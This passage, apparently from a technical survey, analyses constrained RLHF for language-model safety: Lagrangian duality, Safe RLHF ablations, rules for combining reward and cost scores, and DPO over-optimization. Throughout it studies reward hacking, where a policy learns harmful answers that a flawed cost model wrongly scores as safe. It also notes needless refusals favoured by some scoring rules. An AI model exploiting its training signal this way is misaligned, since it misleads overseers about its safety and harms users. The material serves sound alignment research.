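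P* is the best reward achievable under that limit. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty on harm at a fixed rate λ ≥ 0, and g(λ) is the highest value of E[R] − λE[C] that any policy can reach. g(λ) can't be lower than P*, because the solution to the constrained problem is still available and its average cost is zero or less, so the penalty never lowers its score. λ* is the rate that minimizes g(λ), and the duality gap is g(λ*) − P*.

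The theorem is that the gap is zero if the scores are bounded and at least one policy stays under the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). A policy that refuses every request will usually do. The equivalence then follows in one line. For the constrained solution π*,

g(λ*) ≥ E[R] − λ*E[C] ≥ E[R] = P* = g(λ*).

The first and last terms in the chain of inequalities are equal, so all the terms between them are equal too. The constrained solution therefore maximizes R − λ*C, and its average cost equals the limit unless λ* is zero.

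Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero by showing that, for any two policies and any point between their average rewards and costs, a third policy achieves that point. This needs proof because in a many-step problem, averaging two policies' choices at each step doesn't average their results. The curve of best achievable reward against the cost limit is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch it at any point without cutting through it. The slope of that line is λ*. Sweeping the weight and sweeping the limit therefore trace out the same set of best trade-offs.

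For a language model that gets one score per answer, the mixing step is easy: toss a weighted coin for each prompt and answer with one policy or the other. A KL penalty does no damage, since the KL divergence of the mixture is never more than the weighted average of the two. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, put R − λC in place of R in the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, whose weight they call β:

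π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^((R − λC)/β).

At λ = λ* this is the constrained optimum. The formula depends only on the value of R − λ*C for each answer, so the policy is the same whether one model or two supplied that value. A blended score with the same values has the same false peaks, meaning answers that score far above their true quality. In the version that Dai and colleagues implemented, the exponent is 2(R − λC)/(β(1 + λ)), which is also a single fixed score once λ stops changing.

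The theorem doesn't apply exactly to a neural network, which can't represent every possible policy, so the gap for a real model is small rather than zero. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a quantity proportional to the network's approximation error, and the bound is looser when the scores or the multiplier are large. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the gap can be positive because the agent doesn't know exactly how its environment will respond and has to plan for the worst case. Without that uncertainty, the gap returns to zero. A chatbot answering one prompt at a time doesn't have this problem, though an agent working in an unpredictable environment might.

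### Four answers, one of them misjudged

The equivalence matters most when the cost model makes a mistake. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. Three of them, H, A and S, are the same kinds as in the three-answer example, with new numbers. The fourth, M, is a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

| Answer | Reward R | Measured cost C | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3.5 | +2 | Harmful |
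| M | 3 | −1 | Harmful, but scored as safe |
| A | 2 | −1 | Harmless and useful |
| S | 0 | −2 | A refusal |

M scores 3 + λ on R − λC and A scores 2 + λ, so M is one point ahead for any λ. Without a KL penalty, a policy trained with a fixed weight would therefore never give A. It would always give H if λ is below 1/6, M if λ is between 1/6 and 3, and S if λ is above 3.

Under the constraint, the policy can mix answers as long as the average measured cost stays at or below zero. H earns half a point more reward than M, so the best policy uses as much H as the limit allows, giving H one third of the time and M two thirds. Its average reward is 3.17 and its average measured cost is exactly zero. The multiplier is 1/6, the weight at which H and M tie. Every answer the policy gives is harmful. If M's true cost is +1.5, the policy's true average cost is about 1.67, but nothing measured during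 training would reveal it.

A stricter limit wouldn't help. If the average cost had to be −1.5 or lower, the best policy would be half M and half refusals, still without any A. Dai and colleagues originally wanted a limit on every answer, which would rule out H and leave a policy that always gives M.

The KL penalty softens these results without changing them much. If the reference policy gives each answer a quarter of the time and β is 0.5, the multiplier settles at about 0.26, and the trained policy gives H 33% of the time, M 58%, A 8% and S less than 1%. A single preference model that scored H 2.98, M 3.26, A 2.26 and S 0.52 would train exactly this policy under the same penalty.

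Suppose the cost model scores M correctly, at +1.5. Without a KL penalty, the multiplier becomes 0.5 and the optimum is one third H and two thirds A. With the penalty, the multiplier is about 0.67 and A's share rises to 59%. The share of harmful answers falls from 92% to 37% under the same constraint. The remaining harmful answers are mostly due to the averaged limit, which lets the low cost of A offset the cost of H.

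### What the equivalence leaves out

The theorem compares finished policies and gives little information about how to train them. Without a KL penalty, the weighted sum doesn't determine which policy to choose. At λ = 1/6, H and M both score 3.17, so always giving H maximizes R − λ*C just as well as the constrained solution does, even though always giving H has an average cost of +2.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights work. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them, so it should spend a third of its time in each place. If either region gives more reward than the base, the robot stays in one region permanently. If both give less, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for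 the two regions. If all three give the same reward, every route scores equally, so the weights don't favor any route.

Training may also never settle on one policy if the multiplier λ keeps changing. In the four-answer example, when λ drops just below 1/6, the policy switches to H, the measured cost jumps to +2, and λ rises. The policy then switches to M, the cost falls to −1, and λ drops again. Over time this produces one H for every two Ms, as it should, but any version of the model the developer saves will give only one of them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, such a run meets its limits on average and comes close to the best reward, even when no single policy along the way does both. They propose giving λ to the policy as an input and continuing to update λ after training. For a chatbot, that would mean running the cost model whenever the chatbot is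 in use.

The KL penalty removes the ties, because exactly one policy maximizes the penalized objective for each λ, but the policy is still sensitive to λ. Changing λ by δ multiplies the odds of M against H by e^(3δ/β). With β = 0.1, raising λ by 0.1 multiplies those odds by about 20.

Nobody knows λ* in advance, either. Du and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to deal with this. A method by Wachi and others takes λ* as given, and its guarantee weakens without limit as the weight used moves away from the true one. A method by Huang and others calculates λ* first, which is possible because the KL penalty gives g an explicit formula:

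g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_y[e^((R − λC)/β)]],

where y is an answer sampled from the reference policy. The developer can estimate g from the reference policy's answers, find the λ that makes it smallest, and then train once on a fixed weighted sum. This puts the equivalence directly into practice, and it still uses separate reward and cost models to find the weight. Its guarantee assumes that the policy that looks best under the learned cost model really does meet the limit. Du and colleagues call that assumption hard to verify, and M is an example of how it fails.

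Training may also stop short of the optimum. Paternain and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the optimum, assuming that reinforcement learning gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for every λ. The size of that neighborhood depends on this distance, the step size and the network. They tested this on a small grid in which an agent had to cross one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one 99% of the time. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each λ, the gap vanished. When they took a single training step between updates of λ, which is closer to what Safe RLHF does, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. They chose which bridge counted as unsafe, so the agent had no mistaken cost to exploit.

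An adjustable multiplier helps when someone corrects a mistake in the cost model. In the example with the KL penalty, correcting M's cost cut harmful answers to 37% because the multiplier rose. With the weight frozen at 0.26, the same correction would have cut them only to 86%, because much of the probability would have moved to H. The multiplier responds to the harm that the cost model measures, so it helps more when the cost model is good.

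Separate models also preserve more of the information in the labels, and a developer can inspect them one at a time. A researcher who suspects the cost model misses a certain kind of harm can write answers like M and check whether their cost is above zero. With a blended score, it is hard to tell whether M scores higher than A because the model missed the harm or because the extra help outweighed it. The limit is also easier to set than a weight. Paternain and colleagues point out that the relation between a weight and the resulting behavior is far from simple, and that stating the requirement is often much easier.

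The equivalence involves a blended score built to equal R − λ*C. An ordinary blended preference model, trained on overall judgments, would make its own mistakes. Its annotators might notice the harm in M and mark it down, or they might miss harms that a dedicated safety label would have caught. The theorem shows that for every pair of models there is some single score that is just as exploitable, but not whether the single score a developer would actually get is better or worse than the pair. Finding that out takes experiments with trained policies.

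### Switching, multiplying and ranking

Some developers have combined the two scores in ways other than a weighted sum. But any rule that depends only on R and C, and ranks the more helpful answer higher when two costs are equal, will rank M above A. A rule can avoid this only by ignoring helpfulness in some cases, and in those cases it doesn't reward the policy for being helpful.

The rules below require scores between 0 and 1, so helpfulness here is σ(R) and safety is σ(−C). Helpfulness is 0.97 for H, 0.95 for M, 0.88 for A and 0.50 for S. Safety is 0.12 for H, 0.73 for both M and A, and 0.88 for S.

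*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, describes an early alternative that switches between separate safety and helpfulness models, using only one model's score for each answer. The safety score applies if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise the helpfulness score applies. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. The other 45% would be scored only on helpfulness if they came in response to untagged prompts.

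In the example, the policy chooses M on an untagged prompt. Correcting the cost model doesn't change that, because a cost of +1.5 converts to a safety score of 0.18, which is still above the threshold. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness is ignored and the refusal scores highest. The policy is then trained on the safety score alone, so any tendency of the safety model to overrate refusals will show up in the policy.

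Meta's team looked for exploitation by checking the policy against a more general preference model trained on public data, and they saw no divergence. They suspected that repeated rounds of fresh labels had helped. They also had GPT-4 compare their models with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Meta's models less favorably than Meta's own reward models did, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Neither check compared the switch with another way of combining the scores.

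The switch also depends on the tag, and a prompt doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer will be harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* with o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse dangerous requests. It fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material at a distance, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

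Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore score the answer itself. Their method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h · s.

The safety score s measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy. It is 0 for a severe violation and intermediate for minor ones. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it declines but offers clear explanations and useful alternatives, so a safe refusal can still earn a good reward.

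Multiplying has an advantage over adding. In a weighted sum, a large enough reward can outweigh any cost, even if the model has overestimated that reward. In the product, an answer with s = 0 scores 0 however helpful it is, and no answer can score above 1, which limits the effect of an overestimated reward. The product is more lenient toward minor violations, so an answer with s = 0.5 and perfect helpfulness scores the same as a fully compliant one with h = 0.5. And if the safety model mistakes a harmful answer for a compliant one, that answer gets its full helpfulness score. In the example, M scores 0.70, A 0.64, S 0.44 and H 0.12. If M's cost were estimated correctly, its reward would fall to 0.17 and A would score highest.

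To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and one with safe-completions. They gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use, with four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade the results. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts that could serve good or bad purposes, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. But the two training methods also used different example answers, since safe-completion training taught the model to give partial help as well as to comply or refuse. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the multiplication alone. The experiment also didn't compare the multiplication with a weighted sum or a blended score.

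Another option is strict priority, in which a less important score can never overturn a more important one. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to its group. Such methods often rescale every score within the group to the same spread, which can greatly magnify trivial differences. In one of the paper's calculations, a group has eight correct answers, and one of them has a secondary score 0.01 lower than the rest. That answer gets a combined score of −2.47, which is lower than the −1.87 a wrong answer gets in a group where half the answers are wrong.

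CONCUR replaces the secondary scores with the closest ones that never contradict the primary score's ranking. The default version also gives equal secondary scores to answers with full marks on the primary score. Leng and colleagues tested it on math, code, instruction following and writing, with length as the main secondary score. For each of three models, it beat the method it builds on by an average of more than four points across 15 benchmarks. They did not test it on safety, and they warn that when the primary score comes from a judge model, CONCUR makes the secondary scores follow that judge. In writing, where a judge model gave the primary score, the gains were smaller under a second judge from another model family.

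If a developer made safety the primary score, the outcome would depend on how finely safety was graded. With a pass or fail grade, M, A and S would all pass and tie, so M would gain nothing over A, but A would also gain nothing over a refusal. With a graded score, even a slightly safer answer would always rank higher, so the refusal would win. In the table, the rules that pick A when M's cost is correct are the same ones that pick M when that cost is wrong.

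| Rule | Top answer when M is scored as safe | Top answer when M is scored correctly | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | M | A | Harmful answers with low measured cost, or with a reward high enough to outweigh the cost |
| Switch, untagged prompt | M | M | Harmful answers that clear the safety threshold |
| Switch, tagged prompt | S | S | Anything the safety model overrates, including needless refusals |
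| Product | M | A | Harmful answers scored as compliant, and minor violations that are very helpful |
| Priority, pass/fail safety | M, A and S tie | A and S tie | Harmful answers that pass, which rank level with safe ones |
| Priority, graded safety | S | S | Refusals and other answers that the safety model rates slightly too high |

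## The Safe RLHF ablations and reward-shaping baselines

Dai and colleagues trained some policies on one blended preference model and others on separate reward and cost models. Their experiments date from 2023 and used a 7-billion-parameter model, but later work on Safe RLHF still starts from their data and released models. The full method made a weak chatbot much safer and more helpful. It is much less clear which part of the method was responsible, and the experiments provide almost no information about exploitation.

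### Three rounds with Alpaca-7B

The team picked Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, so annotators had varied pairs to compare. The first round included 3,491 safety-related prompts that the model did not yet handle safely. The third included 942 such prompts, plus 636 attack prompts that the researchers wrote. Both answers were harmful in 44% of the labeled pairs in the first round and 6% in the third.

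Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the policy from the third round. Evaluators also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results to Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With human judges, Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 points over Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 237.98 on harmlessness, so it should win about 89% and 80% of the comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31.

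No blended preference model went through the same three rounds, so the evidence on separation comes from the first round alone.

### What each comparison removes

Dai and colleagues trained several alternative policies on first-round data, had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's, and charted the win rates. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the same group's paper on its dataset, gives numbers for what appear to be the same experiments.

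| Training run | Difference from Safe RLHF | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | None | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| PPO on overall rankings | One label, one model, no multiplier | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Classifier cost, maximum | Cost is the highest of 14 harm probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Classifier cost, mean | Cost is the average of 14 harm probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

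The run on overall rankings removes all three separations. Its policy beat Alpaca-7B on both qualities but fell well short of Safe RLHF.

The blended model was also trained without the safe/unsafe labels. This difference has little to do with separation, because a developer could add the labels without a second preference model, for example by training the single model to predict the safety label alongside its score.

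The overall labels were also noisier. Annotators agreed with each other on 61.65% of overall rankings, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for harmlessness. When researchers checked a tenth of the annotations, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The team accepted a batch only if agreement was 90% or higher. Dai and colleagues don't say whether annotators redid the overall rankings, so the blended model may have learned from labels that the team would otherwise have rejected.

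In early consultations, the researchers found that annotators could have trouble labeling the two qualities separately, so they wrote two guides with examples. They also tested about 200 candidate annotators and kept only 70. It is unclear whether annotators had comparable guidance for overall rankings.

The advantage in agreement may also be smaller than the first-round figures imply. In the larger BeaverTails collection of 361,903 ranked pairs, Ji and colleagues found agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as the 61.65% for overall rankings. The comparison is loose because the two collections differ in size and in how many people judged each answer. Agreement on whether an answer was safe was much higher, at 81.68%. In any case, agreement measures noise in the labels. Cleaner labels should reduce ordinary scoring error, but they don't show that a policy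 will have more trouble finding the errors that remain.

Reward shaping is a closer comparison because it fixes only the weight on harm. Dai and colleagues tried weights (ν) of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. At 0.5 and below, and at 5 and above, the policy improved on either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the gains were smaller than Safe RLHF's.

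In theory, a fixed weight at the right value should reach the same policy as the multiplier, so this result needs explaining. The sweep may have missed that value, since it jumps from 0.5 to 1 to 2. Training may also have stopped well short of the optimum, in which case the path λ took would matter as well as its final value.

The implementation may have contributed too. Safe RLHF divides R − λC by 1 + λ, which stops the training signal from growing along with the weight. The reward-shaping formula that Dai and colleagues print has no such division. If the runs used the formula as printed, with the same KL coefficient of 0.1, the exponent that tilts the policy toward high scores would be

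reward shaping: 10 · (R − νC)

Safe RLHF: 20 · (R − λC)/(1 + λ).

Reward shaping's training signal is the same size as Safe RLHF's at a weight of 1, 5.5 times as large at a weight of 10, and about 50 times as large at 100. The runs with large weights would then have differed from Safe RLHF in how hard they optimized as well as in how heavily they weighted harm, and harder optimization brings out exploitation. PPO code often rescales its training signal, which could cancel some of this difference. Either way, a fair sweep would hold the overall size of the signal constant.

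The classifier runs keep the reward model, the multiplier and a separate harm score, but that score comes from a classifier trained to recognize unsafe answers, without rankings. Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's logits (its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities) and found that this improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did. Ji and colleagues used 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and took either the highest or the average probability.

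Both of Ji and colleagues' classifier runs won less often on harmlessness than the blended model (64.50% and 59.07% against 68.64%), though they won more often on helpfulness. So a separate harm score and an adjustable weight did not by themselves make the policy safer than a single preference model did. The quality of the harm score mattered more. Ji and colleagues suggest that the average did worse because an answer flagged in several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than one flagged in a single category. A classifier may also give nearly the same output to all clearly unsafe answers, which gives the policy little information about which are less bad, while rankings do provide that information.

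Dai and colleagues also tried the reverse, training a cost model on rankings without safe/unsafe labels. On first-round test data, it ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.47% for the full cost model, and put 55.4% of answers on the correct side of zero, barely better than guessing, compared with 95.62%. They note that without the safety labels and the multiplier updates, the method reverts to reward shaping.

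### What the comparisons leave unmeasured

Dai and colleagues write that extreme weights lead to "over-optimizing" one objective, by which they mostly mean a poor balance between the objectives. Their chart is evidence that the multiplier found a better balance than seven fixed weights did, but it doesn't show whether the scores stayed accurate under training.

Safe RLHF notes in an appendix that continued training against the same reward and cost models can easily lead to reward hacking, and that the final models were chosen to avoid it. For every method in the comparison, the researchers scored versions of the policy saved at different points in training, using "unified" reward and cost models trained on preference data from all three rounds. They also had people check answers to a small set of prompts. Only versions that did well went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and human judges.

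This is a sensible way to build a good model, and applying it to every method was fair, but it discards the evidence that would show which method resists exploitation. Suppose a blended policy starts to collapse after 100 training steps and a Safe RLHF policy after 1,000. Comparing each at its best point would hide that difference, or show it only as a somewhat higher win rate. The appendix's warning also concerns the reward and cost models themselves, which implies that splitting the score in two didn't remove the problem.

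The unified models are also a weak check. Dai and colleagues didn't train any policy on them, but the unified models learned from the same annotators' labels as the models used to train the policies, so mistakes common to those labels would carry over. The unified models ranked 73.95% of test pairs correctly for helpfulness and 70.44% for harm.

The human harm labels are better evidence. If Beaver-v3 had learned to produce many harmful answers that the cost model scored as safe, people would probably have marked more than 2.45% of its answers as harmful. This evidence is limited because the evaluation prompts include a tenth of the attack prompts from each round, so some closely resemble the training prompts, and because the labels come from crowdworkers following the same definition of harm.

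Dai and colleagues could have made a rough estimate of false acceptances. The unified cost model scored answers to the evaluation prompts from Alpaca-7B and all three Beaver policies, and crowdworkers labeled the same four models' answers as harmful or harmless, but the paper reports the two results separately. Counting how often people found harm in answers with a cost below zero, and checking whether that share grew from round to round, would have tested for exploitation directly. The supplementary files include evaluation data for the blended, classifier and reward-shaping runs, so another team could still rescore some of it with an outside judge.

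In Dai and colleagues' notes on attack prompts, Beaver-v1 was asked about the ideal murder weapon. It declined, discussed which weapons would be easy to conceal or obtain, then declined again. If the cost model had learned to associate the wording of a refusal with safety, it would score such an answer too favorably, and training would make such answers more common. Dai and colleagues instead attribute the answer to an intermediate stage, while the model was becoming both more helpful and more harmless. They don't report the answer's cost, so either explanation is possible. Beaver-v3 refused the same question without giving those details.

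Trends across the rounds are also hard to interpret, because the labels, the preference models and the training prompts all changed together.

The team's sampling method may also have masked some problems. The policies trained at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely wording more common, but the unified models scored answers from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Ji and colleagues report that their trained model still helped with some harmful requests, and that this depended heavily on the temperature.

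### Reruns and new baselines since 2023

Safe RLHF has performed well in at least one independent rerun. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, mainly from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied it to 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. On Llama, Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method tested on 1,024 prompts, as scored by both the released Beaver unified models and GPT-4o-mini. The alternatives included a DPO-type method with safety labels, best-of-N, and several methods that steer an answer as the model writes it. None was a blended preference model or PPO with a fixed weight, so the rerun doesn't test whether separating reward and cost helps.

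The team used best-of-N to pick answers by R − λC, with λ set to 0, 0.6 (the value their method calculated) and 2. The Beaver models scored the answers chosen with λ = 0 as highly harmful and those chosen with higher λ as much safer, but GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings barely changed. Across all the methods, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and only 0.13 for the Beaver models.

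The team concludes that GPT-4o-mini tends to judge the two qualities as one, and it recommends the Beaver models for judging the trade-off. That may be right, and if GPT-4 did the same in 2023, the two win rates that Dai and colleagues report for each policy partly measure the same thing. But exploitation of a cost model would also make the learned cost fall while an outside judge saw little change. The models that picked the answers were trained on BeaverTails, and the Beaver judges were trained on labels from the same group. Human ratings of a few hundred of these answers could help distinguish the two explanations.

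Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, compared Safe RLHF with a fixed penalty. Their policy maximizes

E[R] − λ · max(J_C, 0),

where J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit and λ never changes. The penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit. They also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people had labeled safe or unsafe. On 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks, human judges preferred the new policy's answers over Safe RLHF's 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half.

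So a fixed weight can do better than an adjustable one, at least with a different cost model. Because the cost model and the penalty changed together, we can't tell which change helped. The result complicates the 2023 finding that classifiers make poor cost signals, since this classifier seems to have worked well. Pandit and colleagues also report that 106 of their policy's answers to 120 jailbreak prompts were safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Those counts appear to come from the cost model their policy trained against, so they are much weaker evidence than the human comparisons.

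They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF policy as safe. The new classifier classified 786 of them as safe, and human experts agreed on 714. This is hard to reconcile with the cost model's accuracy of around 85% on its own test data. Pandit and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the rankings. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k safety labels, so they argue that fitting the rankings can push a safe answer's cost above zero.

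That argument doesn't fit the loss Dai and colleagues give, in which every pair includes two safety terms and one ranking term. For the safe-labeled answer with the highest cost C, the ranking term in each pair pushes the cost up with a force of at most ½, while the answer's safety term pushes it down with a force of σ(C), which is more than ½ whenever C is above zero. C therefore can't be positive at the best fit. A more likely cause is that the test prompts were unlike the cost model's training data, or that the model reacts to words such as "unethical" wherever they appear, which Pandit and colleagues also suggest.

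Two other studies use Safe RLHF without testing the effect of separating reward and cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take both images and text. It reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than baselines that each optimize a single objective, aimed at one or the other, but this comparison again changes several things at once. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy directly against the released Beaver unified reward model. It evaluates the policy on fresh prompts but with the same objective used in training, which can show whether the algorithm converges but not whether the answers improve.

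### The missing ablation

To settle the question, an experiment would have to add the separations one at a time and keep training each policy well past the point where a developer would normally stop.

| Run | Rankings | Preference models | Weight on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Overall | One | Set by the annotators |
| Pooled | Separate | One, trained on both sets | Set by the mix of labels |
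| Reward shaping | Separate | Two | Fixed |
| Safe RLHF | Separate | Two | Adjustable |

All four runs would start from the same policy and use the same prompts and answer pairs, with no new labels during training. Every preference model would also learn from the safe/unsafe labels, so that the single models don't lack information about harm. Gao and colleagues found that larger preference models are harder to exploit, so each single model should have as many parameters as the two 7-billion-parameter models combined. The reward-shaping run would need a finer set of weights, including the value at which λ settles in the Safe RLHF run, and the same total pressure relative to the KL penalty.

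A fifth run could test a simpler defense that keeps the single blended model. "Reward shaping" can also mean transforming a single score, as in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). That method centers the score so that it starts near zero, then passes it through a sigmoid, so very high scores earn little extra. Dai and colleagues didn't try anything like this with their blended model. If a method like this made a blended score as robust as two separate ones, the extra labels and the second model would be harder to justify.

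The researchers would save each policy at set KL distances from its starting point and evaluate every saved version. They would also need a common scale, because a point of blended score isn't equivalent to a point of reward. The Bradley–Terry formula can convert each preference model's scores into a prediction of how often the trained policy's answers should beat the starting policy's, which the researchers can compare with how often a judge prefers them. If a reward model predicts that the policy will win 90% of comparisons on helpfulness and it actually wins 70%, the prediction is 20 percentage points too high. For the cost model, averaging σ(C) over the policy's answers gives a rough prediction of the share that people would mark harmful.

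If separation makes the scores harder to exploit, the gaps should open later or grow more slowly in the runs with two models. If it only shifts exploitation to the cost model, the helpfulness gap may shrink while the judge finds more and more harm in answers with a cost below zero. If it only improves the balance between helpfulness and harm, the gaps should be about the same in all four runs at equal KL distance, and the runs would differ only in how they trade one against the other.

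Most of this could use an automated judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) has a suitable setup, which applies the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues to Alpaca-7B, with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and 30,000 relabeled data points. Most of the methods it compares show over-optimization. The separation experiment would need two gold models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and a stated rule for combining them into the overall rankings.

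Human judges would still have to check part of the result, because gold models can share mistakes with the models trained on their labels. Judging 500 answers at each of six points in each of the four main runs would mean judging 12,000 answers, compared with the more than 31,000 pairs that annotators ranked in the first round of Safe RLHF. If about 5% of the answers were harmful, a sample of 500 would measure that rate to within about two percentage points.

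## Training on one blended label, by RLHF and by DPO

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with a policy trained on a single blended preference model, but the blended labels were noisier than the separate ones, which made the baseline weak. The same group at Peking University later tested the blended approach more fairly in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which collected overall, helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs of answers and trained policies on both the overall labels and the separate ones. Other teams have used DPO to train on blended labels without training a preference model, but DPO can also over-optimize.

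### The PKU-SafeRLHF comparison

PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset of 166,800 comparisons. The answers came from three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each built on a different generation of Meta's Llama. For each answer, GPT-4 suggested a harm category and severity with an analysis, and annotators made the final decision. The annotators then compared the two answers in each pair on helpfulness, harmlessness and overall preference.

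Ji and colleagues trained each Alpaca model on this data in two ways, using ordinary RLHF on the overall labels and Safe RLHF on the separate ones. They also ran Safe RLHF on the older BeaverTails labels. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against its starting model, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

| Starting model | RLHF, overall labels | Safe RLHF, separate labels | Safe RLHF, BeaverTails labels |
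|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% | 76.8% / 83.7% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% | 78.7% / 63.8% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% | 74.9% / 77.1% |

On the new data, Safe RLHF did better than blended RLHF in all six comparisons, though its lead on harmlessness for Alpaca1 is too small to be meaningful. Averaged over the three models, it led by about 5 points on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness, compared with about 20 and 14 in the 2023 experiment. One would expect the gaps to narrow like this if noisy overall labels had been holding the blended policy back.

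The choice of labels also made more difference than separating the reward and cost models. Switching Safe RLHF from the BeaverTails labels to the new ones raised its scores by about 11 points on helpfulness and 16 on harmlessness. Blended RLHF on the new labels beat Safe RLHF on the old ones in every cell of the table.

However, win rates against a weak common opponent can hide large differences. On harmlessness, the two Safe RLHF policies trained from Alpaca1 beat the starting model at similar rates, 83.7% and 86.5%. When Ji and colleagues compared those two policies directly, the one trained on the new data won 88.4% of the time. They didn't compare the blended policy directly with the Safe RLHF policy, so the real gap between them could be wider than 4 or 5 points.

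The two runs used the same learning rates and the same weight on the KL penalty, so differences in those settings can't explain the result. But the labels and the algorithm changed together. The Safe RLHF run had two preference models instead of one, safe/unsafe labels that the blended model never saw, and an adjustable multiplier. Any of these could account for its lead. Ji and colleagues also give only one result for each finished policy, so we can't tell whether either approach resisted over-optimization longer.

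They don't say who or what judged the win rates, and the conference version of *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures without naming a judge. Every likely judge has some connection to the training labels. The group recommends its own reward and cost models as evaluators, which were trained on the same dataset. GPT-4 helped produce the labels, and the annotators wrote them.

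### How DPO works

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · e^(R/β). DPO reads this formula backwards. For any policy π, one can work out which score R it would be the best policy for:

R(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

This is the policy's implicit reward. An answer scores highly if the policy has become more likely to give it than the reference model was. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the policy itself can be fitted to the annotators' choices. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the loss is

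−log σ(β · log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

DPO fits the same statistical model as ordinary RLHF, so it has the same Borda-count problem when trained on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

A smaller β lets the policy move further. With β at 0.1, the value in Du and colleagues' experiments, the formula predicts that w beats l 90% of the time only if the policy has raised the odds of w against l by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A factor this large can build up from modest changes, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its words, and a 25% increase at each of 100 steps is enough.

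### Over-optimization without a preference model to attack

In ordinary RLHF, the policy keeps producing new answers, and training reinforces any that the preference model overrates. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never scores the policy's own answers, so it might seem to avoid this problem.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports experiments on Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. The training used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's −log σ with other functions. Each method was run at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

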